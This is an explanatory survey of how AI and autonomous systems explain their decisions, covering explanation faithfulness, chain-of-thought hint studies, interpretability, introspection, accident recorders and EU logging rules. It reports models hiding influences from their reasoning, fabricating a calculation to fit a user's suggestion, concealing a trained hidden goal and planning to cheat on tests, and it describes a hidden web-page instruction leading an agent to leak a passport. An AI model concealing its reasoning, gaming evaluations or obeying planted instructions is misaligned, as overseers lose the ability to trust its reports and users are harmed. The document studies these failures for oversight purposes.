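Later surveys suggest that people want explanations to include valuings, which this combination leaves out. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of why someone had got coffee from a particular place. Participants ranked Harbers's combination below an explanation that combined beliefs with valuings, and below one that compared the chosen coffee with the other options. In a second survey, about a software assistant, valuings again had the strongest link with people's preferences. Winikoff and Sidorenko's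 *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* reports the same preference for valuings and some evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

People can prefer a few well-chosen reasons to a longer list. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people to rate explanations from a kitchen robot on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation that gave the key circumstances behind a surprising action scored 4.38, and one that listed many of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. An explanation that gave only the robot's high-level goal scored 1.59, possibly because the person already knew the goal. In one of their examples, someone asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it opens the dishwasher before collecting any cups. The useful explanation is that it cannot open the door while holding them.

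### Systems with no stated goals

All these methods derive an agent's reasons from an explicit structure of goals and conditions. A neural network that has learned to drive has no such structure, so its explanations must come from another source.

One way to derive the reasons is to ask an expert. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat program that answers questions about remote vehicles such as underwater robots. An expert watched videos of missions and said aloud what the vehicle was doing and why, and the researchers turned his comments into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, the program compares the tree with the state of the mission and gives possible reasons with a level of confidence. For example, it might answer with medium confidence that a vehicle is spiralling up either to get a GPS fix or to reach a safe depth. The method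 works for any kind of software because it doesn't depend on how the software works internally. For the same reason, if the expert misunderstands the vehicle, the program will repeat his mistake.

Another possibility is to observe the system, build a graph of its behaviour, and use the graph to attribute beliefs and intentions to it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* mentions work that already answers simple why-questions this way, and suggests that the approach could be extended to contrastive questions.

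Researchers can also test a system with counterfactual simulation, in which they rerun a situation with one thing changed and see whether the system still acts the same way. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model choose the changes. The model receives a description of a traffic situation and a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" It can use a driving simulator to add or remove a vehicle, change what a vehicle does at a particular time, or check what a vehicle was doing. The model drafts an explanation after each rerun and writes a final answer after up to ten rounds.

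One model attributed vehicle 0's lane change to vehicle 1 merging into its path. It reported that vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when the simulator prevented the merge and when the simulator removed vehicle 1. These reruns are evidence that vehicle 1 caused the lane change, and they didn't require finding a goal inside vehicle 0's software.

Gyevnár and colleagues tried this in ten traffic scenarios with five language models from 2024 and 2025. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with one the researchers had written and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. Access to the simulator raised the average score for every model. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 3.00 to 3.23, and DeepSeek-R1 from 3.73 to 4.00. Claude 3.5 also read the explanations and tried to pick a vehicle's overall goal and its next action, each from four options. The table shows how often it was right for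 explanations written without and with the simulator.

| Explanation by | Goal, without → with | Next action, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

The simulator helped the judge predict goals for four of the five models, but the next action for only two. The figures for the five models have standard errors of about 0.1, so chance could account for many of the differences. The judge did slightly worse with DeepSeek-R1's explanations than with no explanation, even though it had rated them among the most correct.

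The comparison also favours the simulator. A model with the simulator wrote a new explanation in each round, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the one the judge scored highest for correctness and general quality. A model without the simulator had only one attempt. An ordinary user would have no judge to pick the best explanation.

The method is meant for trained systems, but the vehicles in these tests followed planning algorithms, which search through possible manoeuvres. How well it explains a neural network is still untested. The method also needs a simulator in which the system and everyone around it behave much as they would in reality. Developers who train a driving system in simulation already have one to start from, but the rescuer's coordinators might have nothing comparable for a city after an earthquake.

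## When an explanation is true of the system

Winikoff warned that a system that explains itself through a separate model may give reasons it did not use. Suppose a street is missing from the disaster-relief software's map, so the software sends a rescuer past it even though he can hear people calling from there. The software usually skips a street because another team has already reached it, so a separate explanation program reports that as the reason.

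The rescuer could radio the other team and find that it is there. The explanation would then be true of the street but false of the software, which would have sent him past the street whether or not the team was there. If he trusts the software because of this explanation, he is trusting a system with a faulty map, and there may be no other team at the next street missing from it.

### Why a convincing explanation is not enough

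Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* against mistaking a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, for a faithful one, which matches what the model did. One of their examples is a component trained to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. It learns to sound like a person, but nothing in its training checks whether its explanations are faithful. They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that someone will reoffend and a convincing but false account of how the program reached it. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the account and this will have legal consequences.

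People cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Readers can judge only whether the reasons sound good, and those given by a bad program with a skilful explanation component will too. If trust is appropriate only when a system's merits cause it, a plausible explanation alone cannot make trust appropriate.

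An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would rely on the program more often when it was right. In effect, the highlights would be a disguised confidence score. But they would not help an engineer find the cause of an error, and users would have no warning if the highlights stopped matching the program's accuracy.

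For this reason, good user ratings and better user decisions cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Researchers have to test the system itself, even if its designers built it to be readable. For example, belief-desire-intention agents cite the goals they act on but can still report a preference they never had.

### Rudin's objection to approximate explanations

Many explanation tools, including LIME, explain a model by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, people could use it and discard the original; if not, it describes a different model. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and Rudin concludes that people can trust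 neither the explanations nor the original.

Anyone who can run both models will see when their outputs differ, but it is harder to notice when they give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond these correlations. She would call the output of models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

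Her remedy is to make the decision with a model that people can read. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. The readable pneumonia model supports her view. However, Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that neural networks seem to have an advantage in tasks such as translation and image recognition. A readable model may be much worse at these tasks.

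Fleisher also replies that a simplified model can explain something it does not match exactly. Scientists use idealised models that deliberately misrepresent what they study. For example, a physicist who ignores air resistance can still explain why a dropped stone speeds up. On this view, an explanation model need not match the original's output perfectly or calculate it in the same way. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, but she wants to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that readable models also simplify the world.

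This last argument does not refute Rudin's. A readable model may simplify the causes of death from pneumonia, but if a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit, its rules are exactly the rules that produced the decision. The comparison with physics is better, but a physicist knows what she has left out and roughly when it matters. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), approximations can be extremely useful to experts who know when they are inaccurate, but can mislead lay users who take them for an account of how the system works.

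The rescuer is a lay user in this sense. The explanation he receives can leave out most of the computation, but it should not cite a reason that made no difference to his task.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text reads like an explanation, so researchers have tested whether it mentions what influenced the answer. They add something to a question, check whether the answer changes, and see whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

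In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards correct answers. When such training made models exploit hints more, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

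Young repeated the hint experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. He used 300 questions from a broad academic test and 198 graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. The measure was

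faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. One of the six hints only changed the order of the answers, so the text contained nothing to acknowledge. The other five influenced 10,276 answers, and the judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them.

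| What the hint claimed | Answers influenced | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

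Models acknowledged cheating more often than they acknowledged deferring to a professor or to their own supposed past answers. This is a problem for people who rely on the reasoning text, because models encounter a user's opinion in a question much more often than a stolen answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

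Faithfulness rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful, and two models that both had 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young also tried a looser method that counted any reasoning text containing certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, as an acknowledgement. Three language models judged only the remaining texts. This method gave an acknowledgement rate of 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under the stricter method and first under the looser one. A model's reasoning can mention the professor's opinion without showing that the model followed it, so the stricter method is closer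 to what faithfulness requires.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent under the stricter method, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would make the models look less faithful than they were. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models often leave real influences out of their explanations, but do not give a reliable rate for any model in ordinary use.

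In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He interprets this as suppression, though a model that gives a short answer would also leave out the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the answer may miss an influence that is visible in the reasoning text.

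Reasoning text can be unfaithful even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such cases. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and supports it with a different line of reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

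### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning text

A model might also settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. Researchers test for this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. As Young recounts, they found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

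*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests individual steps in the reasoning of 16 models. A step is necessary if the model's answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model can reach the answer from that step alone. If a model really works through a chain of steps, most of them should be necessary and hardly any should be sufficient.

OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned its reasoning through trial and error with rewards, fitted this description on five of six tasks. Between 74 and 88 per cent of its steps were necessary, and at most 2 per cent were sufficient. When general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, judged the sentiment of film reviews or solved school maths problems, fewer than 18 per cent of their steps were necessary. A model that produced reasoning text did not necessarily use it. On the film reviews, the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok-4 scored lower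 than its ordinary mode.

Text with a low score may still be true. The remaining steps may contain enough information to replace the missing one, or the task may be so easy that the model hardly needs to reason in writing, such as recognizing that a review is hostile. Text with a high score may be incomplete, because a hint could have determined which steps the model wrote even if every step was necessary to the answer.

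On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, only 24 per cent of o4-mini's steps were necessary. A doctor would be wrong to rely on the model's medical reasoning just because its reasoning was faithful on other tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg had already recommended measuring faithfulness by degrees, for particular tasks and kinds of input. They called perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find. In practice, an explanation has to be faithful enough for the decision someone will use it to make.

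Reasoning text is more likely to matter when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) measured what models can do without writing reasoning, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They found that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person just over three minutes. This task length had doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median projections are more than seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, though they consider these very uncertain.

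A software agent that works on a problem for hours therefore probably has to write down much of its reasoning. But it could still make a single important choice, such as whether to delete a file, without writing down why. Models are also becoming able to do longer tasks without writing down their reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning text is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

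### Comparing an explanation with the computation

The most direct way to test an explanation is to look at what happens inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method that identifies patterns of activity corresponding to concepts and traces how some of them influence others. Researchers can then suppress or replace a pattern to check whether it affects the output.

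They used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The explanation is plausible because children learn this method at school, and the method adds the numbers correctly, but the model used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums. Nothing in this process would have connected its explanations to that method.

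The researchers also studied reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the square root of 64, as its written reasoning described. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot easily calculate, its reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that the model had done one.

In another version, the user suggested that the final result was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The researchers suppressed the patterns for the numbers involved in this backward step, and the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested other results, its reasoning changed to match. The same kind of suggestion did not affect the square root, which the model always calculated correctly.

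Editing the text might not have revealed this problem. Changing 0.8 to another number would probably have changed the final result, so the step would have counted as necessary. The text was unfaithful because the model chose the number to fit the user's suggestion but presented it as the result of a calculation.

Reading a model's internal patterns can also expose something that its answers leave out. Anthropic studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found patterns inside it that represented these biases. However, they already knew about the goal, so they knew what to look for.

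Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. A calculation may therefore have taken place even if the method doesn't find it. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Rudin's objection also applies to this method, since the researchers' account of the computation is another approximation. Their account is more trustworthy than the model's own mainly because they can test it by intervening in the computation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

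### What models can report about their own states

Claude's false account of how it added numbers raises the question of whether a language model can report anything accurate about its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an "injected thought". Models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept, as when Claude Opus 4.1 identified writing in capital letters. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that in 100 control trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to notice one.

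Even a successful report may be partly invented. Claude described the injected concept as "overly intense", and *Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests that this may have been an embellishment prompted by the question's wording. A user reading the report could not tell the accurate part from the embellishment.

In these experiments, the injection may make the model write words related to the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules this out by injecting the concept during the first part of a conversation and removing it before asking about the injection. The text up to that point is identical whether or not the researchers injected anything, so a model that answers better than chance must be using its hidden states.

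*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses a subtler worry, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. The injection might cause an accurate report without the report depending on the internal state it describes. If researchers inject the concept of bread and the model outputs "bread", the injection may just have made that word more likely. This explains less well why the model reports an injection at all, since bread has no direct connection with injections.

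*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence about how such reports arise. The researchers left the visible text unchanged and varied the position at which they interfered with the model's hidden states. By intervening on particular components, they could influence whether the model reported interference and which position it named. The model may still be detecting only that something is unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish interference with their internal states from manipulation of their input.

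Noticing an injected concept is also much easier than explaining a decision. To explain a decision, a model would have to report the states that influenced that decision, including ones nobody had asked about. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a representation of pain that changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet the model reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

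The researchers could train the model to name the state without error, so better training might make self-reports more faithful. But they knew the correct answer because they had injected the state themselves. When a model makes an ordinary decision, nobody knows in advance which states produced it, so trainers cannot easily tell which explanations to reward. If they reward explanations people find convincing, the model will learn to give plausible ones, whether or not they are faithful.

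## What a system must record so that its failures can be explained

People can check an explanation of a failure only if they have facts about what the system did, and most of these facts are lost immediately unless something stores them. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case devised by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. Investigators would need to know what the car had observed and which road rules and signs it had acted on, and only the car could have stored this information.

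A record contains data about what happened, for example that a car was travelling at 48 km/h and did not brake. It does not by itself explain why, and a World Economic Forum article (2022) about a recorder for robots acknowledges that people still have to interpret its data. But without a record, investigators have nothing to check an explanation against.

Besides each action and its time, a system must record its inputs, so that investigators can tell a faulty sensor from a faulty decision. It must also record its beliefs, or whatever internal state takes their place, because a car's camera can capture a pedestrian whom its software fails to recognise. Investigators also need the options the system considered and the version of its software at the time, since the manufacturer may have updated the software after the crash.

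### What the investigator's questions require

In an example Winikoff imagines, an investigator asks a car why it did not stop for a pedestrian, and eventually learns that the packages the pedestrian was carrying confused the image-processing software. Winikoff suggests that such a car might have three main components. One handles the sensors and controls the speed and steering. Another applies rules to common decisions, such as when to change lanes. The third plans for unusual situations, giving priority to protecting pedestrians, then occupied vehicles, then empty vehicles and property.

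The sensing component, the rules component and the planner may all contribute to a decision not to stop. For example, the sensing component detects an obstacle but does not brake, because another car is close behind. It calls the rules component, which rules out changing lanes and calls the planner. The planner chooses to slow down and hit the obstacle as the least bad option. If the planner has received the wrong classification of the obstacle, it can follow its priorities correctly and still choose to hit a person.

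| The investigator's question | What the car must have recorded |
|---|---|
| Why didn't you stop? | The position and speed of the car behind, and the decision not to brake |
| Why couldn't you do something else? | The manoeuvres that the rules component and planner considered, and why they rejected each one |
| Why did you put the other cars first? | The planner's priorities and the classification it received |
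| Why didn't you recognise a human? | The camera image and the version of the image-processing software |

Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and its own explainer, a program that answers questions about that component. The components need different recorders because they work differently. To explain a rule-based decision, for example, the explainer needs the information that the component treated as true when it chose the rule.

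The investigator would use a single interface without needing to know how the car divides up its work. The interface could send each question to every explainer, or the car could label each action with the component that chose it. A label alone could mislead, because the planner made the final choice in this case but the mistake came from image processing. Winikoff therefore wants answers to include references to other components. The planner's explainer would identify the source of the classification, and the interface could send the next question there.

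### Why the system did not do something else

An explainer can answer "why did you do X?" by tracing which components helped to select X. If the system never took an action, there is no selection to trace. Winikoff sees two ways to answer "why did you not do Y?" The recorder can store the alternatives, or the explainer can go back to the relevant component and explore what it might have done.

If the rules component stores that it rejected a lane change because a vehicle was alongside, the investigator can learn this without rerunning the car's software. But the recorder can store only alternatives that the component evaluated. If the programmers never gave the car a way to sound its horn at an obstacle, the recorder will have no entry explaining why the car didn't honk.

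An explainer that can run the component again can also test possible causes of a failure. It could run the image-processing software on the stored picture, then on a copy with the packages removed. If the software recognised a person only in the second picture, the packages probably caused the error. This test requires the original picture and a working copy of the same software.

The choice affects how much data the car must store. An explainer that reads only recorded data stays separate from the system, but the recorder may need a lot of space. Rerunning the component can reduce the amount recorded. For a belief-desire-intention agent, the plan library already contains the alternatives, so the recorder mainly has to store the agent's beliefs, its choices and the version of the library.

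### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. In a blog post that year, Winfield wrote that operating an autonomous system without one should be illegal. Aviation introduced flight recorders in 1958, and those on modern aircraft store more than 1,000 kinds of data.

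*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later presented a draft standard for recorders in robots that interact with people. One entry in the recorder identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest contain data from the robot's operation, with the date and time.

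The draft gives an example log entry from a small wheeled robot turning left. It contains the battery level, both wheel angles, eight infrared sensor readings and a numbered decision with the reason "obstacle detected". Six sensors read 0.05, while the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. An investigator can therefore see that the sensors had responded to something and need not take the stated reason on trust.

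The format also has separate fields for the position the software commanded a motor to reach and the position the motor actually reached. If the two differ, the decision may have been right and the motor faulty. Another field holds the robot's own time, in case its clock differs from the recorder's.

However, the draft makes most of this information optional. A robot's operational records must include the time and a checksum (a short code for detecting changes to the data), but the sensor readings, commands, decisions and reasons can all be left out. A manufacturer could follow the draft and still leave an investigator unable to tell what the robot had decided.

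The suggested timing also suits slow robots better than cars. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so a pedestrian could step into the road and be hit between two entries.

A broader IEEE standard, published in 2022, grades systems by how transparent they are to each group of people who need to understand them. The table shows the levels for accident investigators, taken from *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes the draft standard in simplified form for robots.

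| Level | What the robot or its designers provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

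Level 4 is the first to require anything like an explanation, and it depends on access to the robot's internal processes. The standard's drafters disagreed about whether a system should interpret its own behaviour, since its interpretation could introduce errors. Storing a reason at the time of the decision prevents anyone from inventing one after the accident. The stored reason may still not reflect how the system made the decision, which is a good argument for keeping the raw inputs too.

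*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed recording the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that does its ethical reasoning. It concluded that an investigator could then discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. This may be true if the governor works through explicit rules and the error lies in those rules. But if the governor received a false description of the scene, the recorded states would show only that it reasoned correctly from that description.

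### What automated cars have to record

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets rules for cars that can keep themselves in lane for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The car must store an entry whenever the automated system:

- switches on or off;
- asks the driver to take over;
- begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre;
- begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping because the driver has not responded;
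- detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and time, and many also give a reason, such as the driver switching the system off by braking. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises a 2022 amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, allowed lane changes and added specifications for data collection.

These entries are best at showing whether a person or the automated system was driving. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a set of slides by a co-chair of the UN working group on these recorders, listed establishing the cause of any crash as part of their purpose. The group later described the main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Winikoff's investigator could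 use the entries to confirm that the car was driving itself, but not to find out that it had mistaken a pedestrian for an object or which manoeuvres it had rejected.

Cars also carry separate crash recorders, which UN Regulation 160 covers. These recorders continuously update data in temporary storage. The version of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also requires them to record if a sensor was not working because of a failure. Without this, an investigator might not know whether a reading was missing because the sensor had failed or because it was switched off.

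The UN has been preparing a wider regulation for automated driving systems. According to another report on GlobalAutoRegs, the working group moved its guidance on recorders into an annex of that regulation and expected to settle the last two open items before June 2026.

### What to keep from a language-model agent

A language-model agent can cause harm in ways that a car's recorder is not designed to capture. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of such harm into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, its tools and the information it encountered. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

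Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel, and the agent emails a scan of her passport to a stranger because it followed hidden instructions on a web page. The page is a contextual factor, poor filtering of web pages is a system factor, and treating the hidden instructions as the user's request is a cognitive error. The table shows how different records would help an investigator.

| What to keep | What it could reveal about the leaked passport |
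|---|---|
| Instructions from the user and the developer | Whether either had asked the agent to send documents |
| Web pages, emails and files that the agent read | The hidden instruction |
| Reasoning text | Whether the agent mistook the instruction for the user's |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent sent, to whom, and any errors |
| Permissions | How the agent got access to the scan and the mailbox |
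| Messages between agents | Whether another agent passed on the instruction |
| Logs from the surrounding software | Whether a filter checked the page and missed the text |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test again |

The log should contain the page itself, because its owner may remove the hidden text before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. Even screenshots of everything in the agent's browser may not be enough, because they might not show, for example, that the user or the agent had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

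A log needs to record which permissions an agent used, because they explain how a mistake could do so much damage. The agent may have used the user's password, the developer's credentials or an account it had created itself, and each calls for a different fix. When agents delegate work to one another, the log also needs identifiers that link each task to the agent that assigned it. Otherwise, an investigator may find the agent that sent out a user's passport but not the one that read the web page that led to it.

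Reasoning text can provide evidence about all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI model whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. But the experiments with hints showed that models often leave real influences out of this text. The hidden instruction may therefore have had an effect even if the text does not mention it.

### Why a rerun may end differently

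An investigator with a complete log can reconstruct what an agent did without running it again. But if the agent's input contained a hidden instruction, she has to start a new run to find out what the agent would have done without it, and that run may go differently for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

One reason is deliberate randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the choice varies, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of random draws. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the temperature, the seed and the exact version of the model.

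Even these may not be enough, because computers round numbers as they calculate. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A model's hardware may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

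The world may also have changed. A search engine may return new results, or a tool may refuse a request because the agent has made too many. Small chances of divergence add up over a long task. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of going the same way, and the chances are independent, a run of 100 steps has a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of matching the original throughout. Feeding the recorded web pages and tool results back to the agent removes some of this variation. It also prevents the rerun from sending the passport again. But once the agent takes a step that it did not take before, the log contains no result to give it, and the investigator needs a simulated tool.

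Comparing many runs is therefore better than relying on one. Suppose the agent emails the passport in 40 of 100 runs with the hidden text and in one of 100 without it. The text then raises the leak rate by about 39 percentage points, which is strong evidence that it can cause such leaks, even if no run reproduces the original word for word.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software for dispatching emergency services, so the disaster-relief software would probably qualify. A provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system.

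| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, and for at least six months |
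| 86 | Deployer | Explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people have a right to an explanation if a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right has exceptions, including for systems used in critical infrastructure.

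The EU originally planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or emergency dispatch, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the other three articles but depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

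Article 12 does not require the system to log its reasons or the options it rejected. A deployer could therefore have a lawful log and still be unable to explain a decision properly. Article 86 also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so someone could ask after eight months, when the deployer may already have deleted the log.

These articles mostly do not apply to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval. The Act separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which called for an account of the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that has stored very little can easily meet such a requirement, because little can be reconstructed.

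### Storage, privacy, tampering and access

The sample log in the draft standard for the ethical black box contains a camera image of 307,200 bytes, and one such image every ten seconds adds up to about 2.7 gigabytes a day. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries, so if the operator keeps using the robot after an accident, the recorder may eventually erase the evidence.

Companies that run language models also delete data to protect privacy. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept model inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have none of their data stored. A company that built a high-risk system on such a service would probably have to keep its own logs to meet the six-month minimum.

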